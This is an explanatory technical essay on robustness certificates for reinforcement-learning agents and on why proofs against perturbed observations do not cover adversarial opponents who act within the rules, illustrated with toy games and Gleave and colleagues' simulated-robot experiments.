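# Why certificates against perturbed observations do not cover opponents who act within the rules

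## Background: certificates for agents, and opponents in a shared environment

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, collects rewards and adjusts itself to collect more. Agents trained this way control simulated robots and play board games better than any human, but an attacker can provoke them into bad mistakes. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that the agent keeps acting well when an attacker or a noisy sensor alters its observations by no more than a stated amount. An adversarial policy attacks the agent by controlling a second player in its environment. It uses only the moves open to that player and has learned which of them make one particular agent fail. How much certificates help against such players depends on the assumptions behind the proofs.

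### State, observation, policy and reward

In *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Lütjens and How (2020) trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting another agent that crosses its path. At each step the environment has a state, which consists of where the two agents are, how fast they move, and where the robot has to go. The robot's sensors turn the state into an observation, a list of numbers giving the goal, the size of each agent, and the other agent's position and velocity. A policy, here a neural network, uses the observation to choose one of eleven movements. The environment then moves to a new state and gives a reward, which is positive at the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and zero otherwise. Training tries to maximize the total reward over a whole run, or episode. Usually each reward is multiplied by a discount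 factor γ, a little below 1, once for every step of delay, so that earlier rewards count for more.

The network estimates a value for each movement, which is the total reward the robot can expect if it makes that movement now and then acts as usual. The robot takes the movement with the highest value. Many certificates are statements about these values.

### Measuring a perturbation

A perturbation, written δ, is the difference between what the sensors should report and what the policy receives. Proving anything about small perturbations requires a way to measure their size, and there are several. Suppose the robot tracks the other agent's east position, north position and speed, and an attacker shifts the reading by δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0).

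- The ℓ0 norm counts the numbers that changed: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but the literature treats it as one.)
- The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0.09 + 0.16 + 0) = 0.5.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change: 0.4.

For p ≥ 1, the general formula is ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), which approaches the ℓ∞ norm as p grows. The ℓp ball of radius ε around an input contains all inputs within ℓp distance ε of it. With ε = 0.45, the shifted reading above lies inside the ℓ∞ ball but outside the ℓ2 ball.

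A radius therefore means little without its norm and units. Changing every pixel in an 84-by-84 greyscale frame of an Atari video game by one brightness level, or 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, produces a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.004, an ℓ2 norm of about 0.33 and an ℓ0 norm of 7,056. Robots add a further difficulty because positions, angles and joint torques have different scales. Everett and colleagues handle this by giving each number its own limit, and in the collision task they let the attacker perturb only the other agent's observed position.

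### The attack model behind the certificates

The certificates all assume that the attacker changes only what the policy observes. At step t, the environment is in the true state s_t. The attacker adds a perturbation δ_t, with norm at most ε, to the observation. The policy receives s_t + δ_t and picks an action, and the environment then moves on from s_t, not from the perturbed observation. In the robot example, the other agent walks where it would have walked anyway, but its reported position is shifted, so the robot steers into a spot that looks empty in its input.

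The standard formalization of this picture is the state-adversarial Markov decision process, introduced by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states under each action. Zhang and colleagues add an adversary who shows the policy another state from a permitted set B(s) in place of the true state s. In their experiments, B(s) is an ℓ∞ ball around s. Most research on robust reinforcement learning concerns attackers who tamper with observations, according to *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025), which studies tampering with actions instead.

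A toy example from Zhang and colleagues, with three states, two actions and γ = 0.99, shows how much reward an agent may have to give up for robustness in this model. The policy that is optimal without an adversary earns 100 from every state. An adversary who may report any state as any other can make that policy choose wrongly every time, so that it earns nothing. A policy that picks either action with equal probability earns 50 with or without the adversary, because it ignores its input.

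The general result behind the example is that the reward a policy loses to the worst adversary is at most a constant times the largest shift in its action probabilities that any permitted replacement can cause. When γ is 0.99, the constant is nearly 20,000 times the largest single reward. No policy can lose more than 200 times that reward, so the bound is informative only if the probabilities shift by less than about one percentage point. For an agent that always takes its highest-valued action, the probabilities either stay the same or shift completely, so the natural thing to prove is that the action stays the same.

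### Per-step certificates

A per-step certificate proves that, for a single decision, no perturbation δ of the observation with norm at most ε changes the policy's action. Where actions are continuous, such as the force on a joint, it instead proves that the action changes by no more than a stated amount.

Nobody can try every δ in the ball, so the proof uses intervals. Interval bound propagation replaces each number sᵢ in the observation with the interval from sᵢ − ε to sᵢ + ε. It then carries the intervals through the network layer by layer to get a lower and an upper bound on the value of each action. *DRL-Based Robust Multi-Timescale Anti-Jamming Approaches under State Uncertainty* (2025) applies this method to agents that have to avoid radio jamming.

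A one-layer network with two inputs illustrates the test. The inputs are x = 1 and y = 0.5, action A has value 2x − y, and action B has value 0.5x + 0.5y. Without perturbation, A is worth 1.5 and B 0.75, so the policy picks A. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, A can drop by at most 0.3 and B can rise by at most 0.1. A is then worth at least 1.2 and B at most 0.85, so the action cannot change. At a radius of 0.2, A might drop to 0.9 and B might rise to 0.95, so the test fails.

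But the action cannot change there either, because A and B depend on the same x and y, and their difference, 1.5x − 1.5y, never falls below 0.15 inside the ball. A failed certificate therefore does not show that an attack exists. Bounding the difference directly is the better method, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes it for classifiers. Deep networks make the bounds looser. Their units typically pass positive numbers on and turn negative ones into zero, and where an interval straddles zero, the method has to enclose the bend between straight lines. Computing the exact bounds is an NP-complete problem, which makes it impractical for large networks during live operation.

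Everett and colleagues used the bounds to choose actions. Their robot has only a reading that may be false, so they draw the ball around that reading, assume the true state lies inside it, and let the robot take the action with the highest guaranteed value. They tried the same rule on Cartpole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps. A perturbation of 0.075 in each of the four sensor readings cut the ordinary agent's score from 200 to 105, and the cautious rule with a radius of 0.1 brought it back to 200. Too large a radius makes the agent perform worse. At 2.0, the collision-avoiding robot runs away and never reaches its goal. However, the guarantee bounds only the network's estimate of future reward, not the reward itself.

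Zhang and colleagues instead trained agents so that the top action stays ranked first throughout the ball, and then counted the decisions for which the bounds prove that it does. At a radius of one brightness level per pixel, they could certify every action in the Atari games Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. In Pong, attacks of that size lowered a conventionally trained agent's score from 21, the best possible, to −21, the worst, while the certified agent still scored 21.

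In Pong, certifying every action directly gives a guarantee on the final score. In RoadRunner it does not, because one changed action can lead to a very different course of play, where the certificates for the original course no longer apply. Zhang and colleagues concluded that certifying the total reward was impossible for most tasks.

### Total-reward certificates

A year later, Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, obtained a certificate by no longer requiring a guarantee for each action. In Pong, it hardly matters what the paddle does while the ball is far away, so requiring a guarantee for every action is too strict. Before the policy receives each observation, their agent adds random noise drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The attacker has a single budget B for the whole episode, which limits the ℓ2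 norm of all the perturbations δ₁, δ₂, … concatenated into one vector. The attacker may watch the episode unfold and save the budget for the decisive moment.

The theorem is short. Suppose that the noisy agent, left alone, collects a total reward of at least C with probability p. Against any attacker within the budget, it still collects at least C with probability no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

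where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If p is 95% and the budget equals one standard deviation of the noise, the guarantee is 74%. At two standard deviations it is 36%. Repeating the calculation for many thresholds C gives a lower bound on the expected total reward.

Kumar and colleagues first prove that the attacker gains nothing by randomising. They then show that, in the worst case, no adaptive attack does more harm than one that uses the entire budget on a single number in the first observation. This reduces the problem to comparing two bell curves whose centres are B apart, and a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933 identifies the worst case. The proof requires no knowledge of the network or of the environment's inner workings, but it does require p. The researchers estimate p by letting the agent play 10,000 episodes, so the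 certificate holds with 95% confidence.

The noise lowers the agent's reward, and adding more noise to certify a larger perturbation budget lowers it further. Long games are also harder to certify. Kumar and colleagues certified a single round of Pong, which takes about 100 steps, but their guarantee for a full game to 21 points was too weak to be useful. It allows for a worst case in which one perturbation ruins all later rewards, even though losing a round of Pong barely affects the next.

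Later work has mostly tried to improve the certificates within the same set-up. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) trains the policy to widen the gap between its best and second-best action under noise, which doubled the certified reward on one version of Cartpole. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) replaces the thresholds with a direct optimisation over probability distributions, which also handles ℓ1 limits on observations and ℓ0 limits on tampering with actions.

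Li, Panda and Xiang (2026) published the newest extension of that work, *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*. They certified a risk-averse measure of total reward, which gives lower scores to policies whose results vary a lot. Risk-averse training raised the certified bounds up to a point, beyond which the policies became too cautious and the bounds fell. To keep the mathematics tractable, they assume that the attacker perturbs only the initial state, which Kumar and colleagues had identified as the worst case for ℓ2 budgets. The attack model has not changed since 2020. The attacker falsifies what the agent observes, within a limit on the norm of the change, and leaves the environment itself unaltered.

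The table collects typical radii. MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots, and Lunar Lander is a simulated landing task.

| Work | Task | Norm and scope | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Atari games | ℓ∞, each step | 1/255 of the brightness range |
| Zhang and colleagues | MuJoCo robots | ℓ∞, each step | 0.05 to 1.5, on normalised readings |
| Everett and colleagues | Cartpole | ℓ∞, each step | about 0.1 |
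| Wang and colleagues | Cartpole | ℓ2, whole episode | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | Atari games | ℓ2, whole episode | up to about 0.4, brightness scaled to 0–1 |
| Li and colleagues | Lunar Lander, Cartpole | ℓ1 and ℓ2, whole episode | 0 to 1 |

The whole-episode budgets are small, even though the figures are larger than 1/255. An attacker uses up an ℓ2 budget of 0.4 on an Atari game by changing one pixel once by 102 of its 255 brightness levels, or every pixel of one frame by about 1.2 levels. Certificates at the upper end of a range can also guarantee very little. The noise in Li and colleagues' Lunar Lander experiments has a standard deviation of 0.05, so a budget of 0.2 is four standard deviations, which by the formula above reduces a 95% chance of success to a guarantee of less than 1%.

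### Opponents in the same environment

So far we have treated the other agent in the robot's path as part of the environment. Now suppose that someone controls it and wants a collision. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) describes this situation as a two-player Markov game, a model that goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. The game has a set of states, and each player has its own set of actions. At every step both players act, their actions together determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives its own reward. Both players observe the true state, and either can change it by acting.

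The victim is the agent under attack, and an opponent is any other agent in the environment, hostile or not. An adversarial policy is an opponent's policy that an attacker has trained to make one particular victim fail. It uses only the actions that the game allows the opponent. Gleave and colleagues used such policies to beat simulated humanoid robots, and later adversarial policies beat superhuman Go programs.

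Finding one takes no special theory, provided that the victim's policy stays fixed while the attacker learns. Say that in a certain position the victim swerves left 80% of the time and right 20%. For the attacker, "moving left from here ends in a collision with probability 0.8" is then simply a fact about the surroundings, like the friction of the floor. Gleave and colleagues write this as

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s).

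Here T gives the probabilities of the next state in the two-player game, a_α is the attacker's action, and a_ν is the victim's, drawn from the victim's policy π_ν. The second player does not appear on the left-hand side, so the attacker faces an ordinary Markov decision process with the victim as part of the environment, and can train on it with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Even an attacker who knows the rules of the game perfectly has to learn by playing, because the victim's policy is a black box. Playing is enough, since the attacker needs only to see how the victim acts, not the weights of its network.

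Gleave and colleagues argue that a fixed victim is a realistic assumption, since developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. A victim that kept learning would break the reduction to a single-player problem, because the attacker's environment would keep changing. A victim with memory complicates the reduction less, because its memory becomes part of the state, though the attacker cannot see it. Zhang and colleagues show that when the victim's policy is fixed, the worst perturbations of its observations are also the solution of a single-player problem.

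### Best response, exploitability and Nash equilibrium

In game theory, the best response to a victim's fixed policy is the opponent's policy that minimizes the victim's expected total reward. A policy's exploitability is how far its expected reward against a best response falls below the highest expected reward that any policy can guarantee. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the victim's equilibrium policy has zero exploitability.

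Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. The equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time, and no opponent can push its average score below zero. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to an opponent who always plays paper, so that policy has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each loses an average of 0.25 points a round to the same opponent.

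Exploitability compares a policy with the best achievable worst-case result rather than a perfect score, because the best achievable result is sometimes poor. For example, a slow robot may be unable to escape a fast one that is trying to ram it. Gleave and colleagues studied only zero-sum games for a related reason. In a partly cooperative activity such as driving, others may be able to exploit even the best policy.

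An attacker who trains against a frozen victim searches for the best response to that victim, and will usually find only an approximation. In a symmetric zero-sum game, an optimal strategy at least breaks even on average against any opponent, so a single opponent who wins most of its games against the victim proves that the victim's exploitability is well above zero. Failing to find such an opponent proves much less, since a longer or better search might have succeeded.

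## Theory: what a norm ball leaves out

### Two guarantees side by side

Let J(π, α, δ) stand for the total reward that the victim can expect over an episode. Here π is the victim's policy, α is the opponent's policy, and δ is the whole sequence of perturbations. An observation-norm certificate for the total reward has the form

J(π, α₀, δ) ≥ c for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where c is the certified reward, ε is the radius of the ball, and α₀ is the one opponent that was present when researchers computed the certificate. Anyone who wants to know how the victim fares against opponents who keep to the rules needs something else:

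J(π, α, 0) ≥ c for every opponent policy α.

In this opponent guarantee, the perturbation is zero throughout, because the victim's observations are truthful, and the opponent varies instead.

The only case that the two guarantees share is J(π, α₀, 0), the usual opponent with unperturbed observations. The certificate extends this case to a limited range of perturbations with the same opponent, while the opponent guarantee extends it to all opponents without any perturbation.

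Published theorems rarely mention α₀, because the environment's transition probabilities already contain it:

T_ν(s, a_ν) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_α drawn from α₀(· | s).

Gleave and colleagues apply the same step in reverse, treating a frozen victim as part of the attacker's environment. A new opponent changes T_ν, so the victim faces a different decision problem from the one the certificate covers.

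In the Pong certificate of Kumar and colleagues, α₀ enters the formula through p, the noisy agent's chance of winning a round without an attacker. They estimated p in rounds against the game's own computer-controlled paddle. With a p of 95% and a budget of one standard deviation of the noise, the guarantee was 74%. If somebody took over that paddle and learned to win 95% of the rounds, p would be 5% and the same formula would give 0.4%. The theorem is correct in both cases, but a user cannot infer from the 74% guarantee how the agent will do against the new opponent.

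For ordinary Pong agents, such a paddle is easy to find. In *Does DQN really learn?*, He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) trained an agent for 45 million steps against the built-in opponent. The agent perfected a shot towards the top or bottom of the screen that the built-in paddle cannot return. They then trained a new opponent against the finished agent, and it reached the maximum score of 21 within about a million steps. They did not certify their agent, but its skill depended on α₀ in the same way a certified agent's may.

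A per-step certificate guarantees that no perturbation within ε changes the victim's action at observation s. This depends only on the victim's network, so it stays true whoever the opponent is. If it holds at every state, then J(π, α, δ) = J(π, α, 0) for every opponent α and every δ in the ball. The victim then does exactly as well with perturbed observations as with unperturbed ones, even if that means losing every game to α.

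None of this contradicts the researchers who developed the certificates. Zhang and colleagues note that their model differs from a two-player Markov game, in which the opponent's action can change the true state. Everett and colleagues leave adversarial behaviour by a second agent out of scope, apart from one short experiment. Kumar and colleagues mention settings with several agents as possible future work.

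McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish observation attacks from state attacks within a single time step. An observation attack changes what the victim sees but leaves the true state alone, as do the attacks that the certificates cover. A state attack changes the state itself, so the victim observes the new state correctly, and the reward and the next state depend on it. An opponent's move resembles a state attack, except that the opponent can reach only the states that the rules and the victim's own actions allow.

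The two problems also differ mathematically. McMahan and colleagues show that once the attacker may falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general. Without observation attacks, they can compute optimal defences that depend only on the current state, in time polynomial in the size of the environment. Zhang and colleagues prove that against a worst-case falsifier, there may be no single policy that is best in every state. Such a policy always exists in Shapley's zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards.

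Adding agents to the perturbation model does not make a certificate cover opponents who act within the rules. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) gives each agent in a Markov game its own adversary, but each adversary can only falsify its agent's observations, not change the true state.

### A goalkeeper who trusts the kicker's lean

An invented penalty shoot-out is simple enough to work out by hand. The kicker first leans to one side. The goalkeeper observes the lean as a number x between −1 (fully left) and 1 (fully right), where left and right are from the keeper's point of view. Then the kicker shoots left or right and, at the same moment, the keeper dives left or right. The keeper saves every shot on the side it dives to and no others.

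Normal kickers lean to −0.8 or 0.8, equally often, and shoot the way they lean 90% of the time. A keeper trained on them learns to dive towards the lean and saves 90% of their shots.

This keeper's certificate covers large perturbations. At x = 0.8, any perturbation smaller than 0.8 leaves a positive number, so the keeper still dives right. Likewise, at x = −0.8 it still dives left. (The choice of norm does not matter here, because for a single number every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1 is the size of the change.) The certified save rate is therefore 90% for any radius below 0.8. That is up to 40% of the sensor's range, compared with 1/255 in the Atari experiments.

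Now suppose a kicker leans to 0.8 and shoots left. He scores every time because the keeper dives the wrong way. The keeper correctly observes the lean as 0.8, so the perturbation is zero. The certificate still holds, since no small error in the reading would have changed the dive.

The goalkeeper fails because the relation between a truthful cue and what follows it has changed. Its input is familiar, since 0.8 is one of the two leans it saw throughout training. Real adversarial policies usually also push the victim into unfamiliar observations, often far from ordinary ones, which gives it a second reason to fail.

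Something similar seems to have happened to real Pong agents. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents that frequently won with 21 points against the scripted paddle they trained against, which always followed the ball. Against a paddle that followed the ball only part of the time, or against a human, they did no better than random moves. The suggested explanation is that they used the other paddle's position as an extra clue to where the ball was. That clue was accurate during training but became useless against a different opponent, even though the agents' observations of the game were still correct.

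### Making the ball bigger

Enlarging the goalkeeper's ball does not solve the problem. From a lean of 0.8, a radius of 1.8 covers every possible lean, and a radius of 2 covers them all from any starting point. But the keeper who follows the lean fails at that radius, because an attacker can reverse every reading and cut the keeper's save rate to 10%.

Two other keepers pass. One always dives left, and the other picks a side at random. Neither uses its input, so no perturbation affects them.

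| Keeper | Saves against normal kickers | Certified, radius below 0.8 | Certified, radius 2 | Saves against the worst kicker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dives towards the lean | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Always dives left | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Dives at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The always-left keeper and the random keeper have the same score against normal kickers and the same certificate at every radius, so no calculation based on the certificates could distinguish them. Yet a kicker who always shoots right beats the always-left keeper every time, while no kicker can lower the random keeper's score below 50%.

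The random keeper also has the best possible worst case, because a kicker who tosses a coin and ignores his own lean holds any keeper to 50%. Its exploitability is therefore zero, while the other two keepers have an exploitability of 50 percentage points each. Guarantees that cover a range of opponents do exist. For example, *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives a limit on a card player's expected loss per hand, which held in all 12,000 test hands against opponents who adapted to the player.

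The comparison does not depend on norms either. We could replace the norm ball with any set of false observations, even the set of all possible ones, and the always-left keeper would still pass. Allowing more false observations does not add the second kicker that the certificate lacks.

### Perfect play without a certificate

A policy can also be safe against every opponent yet have no certificate. Another invented example is a program for noughts and crosses. It receives nine numbers, one for each square: 1 for its own mark, −1 for the opponent's, and 0 for an empty square. It looks up the position in a complete table of best moves and resigns if the nine numbers match no entry.

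Nobody can beat this program with legal moves, because perfect play always secures at least a draw. But if an attacker changes a single 0 in its input to 0.001, or makes any smaller change, the program resigns. Nobody can therefore certify it at any radius above zero. An opponent cannot exploit this weakness, because no legal move changes the input by so little.

The program is contrived, but attackers who add noise to images often rely on impossible inputs too. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the perturbed images in standard attacks often fall outside the states that the environment's physics engine can generate. The paper proposes a stronger attack in which an image-generating model produces a realistic picture of a different situation. This attack has no ℓp limit, but it still shows the victim something that has not happened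 and leaves the opponent in the environment unchanged.

Opponents are therefore weaker than falsifiers in one respect and stronger in another. Gleave and colleagues point out that a pedestrian can affect a self-driving car's camera image only by physically acting, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. Similarly, a trader can send orders to an exchange but cannot alter what a competitor's program sees of other people's orders. But the pedestrian and the trader are not limited to small changes, and their actions have real consequences.

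### Centring the ball on a normal opponent

In Gleave and colleagues' experiments, the opponent won mainly through what the victim saw of it, and hardly by pushing. Everett and colleagues comment that such an opponent "essentially becomes an observation model adversary". If so, a certificate might cover it. Let s be the state that a normal opponent would have produced and s′ the state that the adversarial one did produce, and call the difference s′ − s a perturbation. If s′ lies within the ball around s, the certificate applies, and the victim provably acts at s′ as it would have at s.

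The right action at s may be wrong at s′. Suppose a robot is driving straight ahead and another agent stands 0.2 m to the right of its path, so the robot should pass on the left. Its sensors then report the agent 0.2 m to the *left* of the path. If the reading is false, the robot should still pass on the left, but if the agent has really stepped across, the robot should pass on the right. The policy receives the same numbers in both cases, so it cannot get both right. A per-step certificate with a radius of 0.4 m around the agent's original position requires the robot to pass on the left, which causes a collision if the agent has moved.

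Research on image classifiers shows how much this can matter. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a classifier of handwritten digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. They altered test images within that radius to try to turn each digit into a different one. Human judges saw a new digit in 37% of the images altered by an algorithm and 88% of those altered by hand. The classifier mostly kept its old answers, as the certificate required. It agreed with the humans on 60% of the algorithm's images but only 12% of the handmade ones, and the latter rate is no better than chance. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) had already found that classifiers trained to withstand norm-bounded perturbations make more errors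 of this kind than undefended ones.

A smaller radius does not solve the problem, as Tramèr and colleagues show. For a given image, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a different digit. Under an ordinary norm, some images further away than ε* still show the original digit, such as a copy shifted sideways. A classifier robust only up to ε* may misread those, while one robust beyond ε* must misread the nearest image of a different digit. A better distance measure would avoid this dilemma, but they prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because such a measure would let anyone classify a new image by its nearest labelled neighbour. The same reasoning suggests that a norm under which the right action never changes inside the ball would already contain most of what a perfect player knows.

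Agents have one advantage over classifiers, in that a slightly wrong action is often almost as good as the right one. If small changes of state alter rewards and transitions only a little, then an action that is good at s is nearly as good at s′, and re-centring works approximately. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) shows that in such smooth environments, policies that respond smoothly to their observations are both robust and effective, and it uses this principle to train several agents together. Contests tend to be less smooth. A small change in a ball's position can decide whether it crosses the line, and in Go a single stone can decide whether a large group survives. Re-centring also requires the opponent to stay close to normal behaviour, which an opponent using an adversarial policy has no reason to do.

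### Opponents who move slowly

A physical opponent cannot change position instantly. If it walks at 1 m/s and the robot makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, the opponent moves only 0.05 m between decisions. A certificate with a radius of 0.1 m would seem to cover that movement.

But in 100 steps, or five seconds, the opponent moves 5 m. At each step, the certificate compares the robot's reading with the true value, and with an accurate sensor the difference is always zero. Meanwhile, the situation moves further from the one a normal opponent would have produced, and no per-step radius limits that distance.

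Per-step certificates can be chained along the opponent's whole walk only if the robot never reacts to the opponent. Setting aside the robot's own movement, suppose that every state along the walk has a certificate with a radius of at least 0.05 m. The certificate at the start guarantees that the robot acts the same way after the opponent's first step, the next certificate extends this to the second step, and so on. After 100 steps, the robot is still doing what it did when the opponent was 5 m away. A robot that does react has to change its action somewhere along the walk, and the certified radius shrinks to zero as the opponent approaches that point. The goalkeeper's certified radius shrinks in the same way near x = 0. At a lean of 0.03, the dive is safe only against errors below 0.03.

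Kumar and colleagues' budget runs over the whole episode, so it looks better suited to movement that adds up. Take a normal opponent who stands still as the reference. An opponent who walks away in a straight line is 0.05 m off after one step, 0.1 m after two, and 5 m after a hundred. The ℓ2 norm of all these differences together is

0.05 × √(1² + 2² + … + 100²) ≈ 29 m.

To turn a 95% chance of success into a guarantee of 74% with that budget, the robot would have to add noise with a standard deviation of 29 m to its position readings, and it could then hardly detect a movement of 5 m. The certificate would still have the drawback of re-centring, since it treats the opponent's real movement as a false reading.

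For agents that see images, even a single small movement can be a large perturbation. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) observe in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that shifting an image by one pixel is a subtle change to a human eye but, for most images, a large perturbation in any ℓp norm. A Pong paddle that moves by one pixel changes the brightness of the pixels at its edges by far more than the 1/255 that Zhang and colleagues' certificates cover. So those certificates could cover every action in Pong without implying that the agent ignores the other paddle.

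Some perturbation models do include continuity over time. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) studies attackers whose perturbation at each step must stay close to the one before. Existing robust agents performed poorly against some of these attacks. But each perturbation must also stay within ε, so the observation never differs from the true state by more than ε, however long the attack lasts, whereas an opponent who walks away changes the true state itself.

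The best evidence for using norm balls against opponents is a short experiment by Everett and colleagues. Their collision-avoiding robot had trained among agents that cooperated or walked straight to their own goals. They then introduced a hostile agent. Once a second, it chose at random between heading for the robot's projected position and continuing towards its own goal, and the strongest version headed for the robot every time. The robot's observations were accurate throughout, but it still applied its cautious rule and allowed for other positions within a certain radius of the reported one.

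This worked to a degree. Larger radii led to fewer collisions, and stronger attackers tended to require larger radii. The gain in reward was smaller than against falsified observations, and very large radii again made the robot too cautious. Larger radii helped because a robot that allows for several possible positions of the other agent keeps its distance, so an attacker cannot get close enough to cause a collision. In this task, a movement that is safe for one position is usually safe for neighbouring positions too. The goalkeeper cannot protect itself in a way comparable to keeping its distance.

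The result is also purely empirical. The network learned its value estimates among agents that were not hostile, so bounds on those estimates do not limit the number of collisions. The hostile agent followed a fixed script and did not learn from the robot's reactions, but an opponent who learned might well exploit the robot's extra caution, for instance by walking towards the robot whenever it approached its goal.

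### Norm balls as a local approximation

Nobody meant a norm ball to describe every attacker, as a defender of certificates can point out. Two papers from 2018 describe what the approximation omits.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) starts from the worst-case risk, the largest loss a model suffers on any input that can occur. Searching all inputs is infeasible, so researchers use a local version. They draw an input x from the data distribution D, look for the largest loss among inputs within distance ε of x, and average the result over D. Standard optimisation methods can handle this smaller search. If ε is small enough, every input in the neighbourhood has the same correct answer as x, so researchers can identify mistakes without labelling each new input.

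Uesato and colleagues call this local risk a proxy for the worst-case risk and point out that it is a lower bound, so it does not show how much worse the true worst case can be. With a loss of 1 for every goal, the keeper who follows the lean has a local risk of 0.1 at any radius below 0.8, but a worst-case risk of 1, because some kickers lean one way and shoot the other. Averaging over D gives these kickers little weight because they occur only 10% of the time. The defender of an image classifier can at least hope that the test images resemble the images in use, but D describes normal kickers, and an opponent who picks his own policy also picks how often each case comes up.

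Gilmer and colleagues object to the starting point as well as the radius. They found well over fifty papers on defences in which the attacker receives a random example from the data and may change it by at most ε. Real attackers seldom work like that. A spammer writes a message from scratch. Somebody who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which is easier than designing a subtle sticker, requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a convincing example.

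They also reject simply increasing ε. At a given distance from an original image, some images look almost identical to it and others look obviously different, so no single radius separates what an attacker might do from what he would not. They recommend starting with the attacker's actual options and constraints. For the opponents considered here, the rules of the game already list those options and do not limit how far the resulting observation may lie from a normal one.

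## Controlled experiments in simulated sports

### Four games between two robots

The adversarial policies of Gleave and colleagues played games in which two simulated robots compete. Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had created these games in 2018 with the physics simulator MuJoCo.

- In You Shall Not Pass, a runner and a blocker start face to face. The runner wins by crossing a finish line behind the blocker, and the blocker wins if the runner never gets there.
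- Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. The kicker wins if the ball goes between the posts. Otherwise the goalkeeper wins, provided that it has stayed close to its goal.
- In Sumo Humans, two wrestlers start at random places in a round arena. A wrestler wins by remaining on its feet after the other has fallen.
- Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. The other three games use humanoids.

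Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. These numbers come straight from the simulator, so every observation is accurate.

The victims were eleven of the trained players that Bansal's group had released. They had learned by self-play, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1,360 million steps. Gleave (2020) points out in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that many developers use self-play because it approximates a Nash equilibrium, and that no opponent could have exploited these players if they had reached one. All the victims except the runner have networks with memory.

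### Training the attackers

Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker from a randomly initialised network against one frozen victim for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's own training. The attacker received a single reward at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, with no separate reward for confusing the victim. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm that improves a policy in small updates. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. For each victim, they trained five attackers from different random seeds, kept the best one and tested it over 1,000 games.

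They also changed one rule of the sumo games. Originally, a match was a draw if a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. They counted such a fall as a loss, so that an attack could succeed without contact.

### Winning from the ground

The best blocker in You Shall Not Pass never stands up. It lies on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner falls over without being touched. This blocker wins 86% of its games, compared with 47% for the usual opponent α₀, which gets up and stands in the runner's way. The runner's chance of winning therefore drops from 53% to 14%, even though the perturbation δ is zero in every game.

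The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend doesn't stand up or touch the kicker. Against the median victim, it does better than the best normal goalkeeper.

In Sumo Humans, an attacker who lies down loses at once. There the attacker learned to kneel in the middle of the arena, and the results depended heavily on the victim. The first victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the kneeling robot. Against the second and third victims, the attacker won 62% and 45% of games, which is less than the best normal wrestlers managed. (The 88% counts falls and the other two figures count wins, but a wrestler who falls normally loses.)

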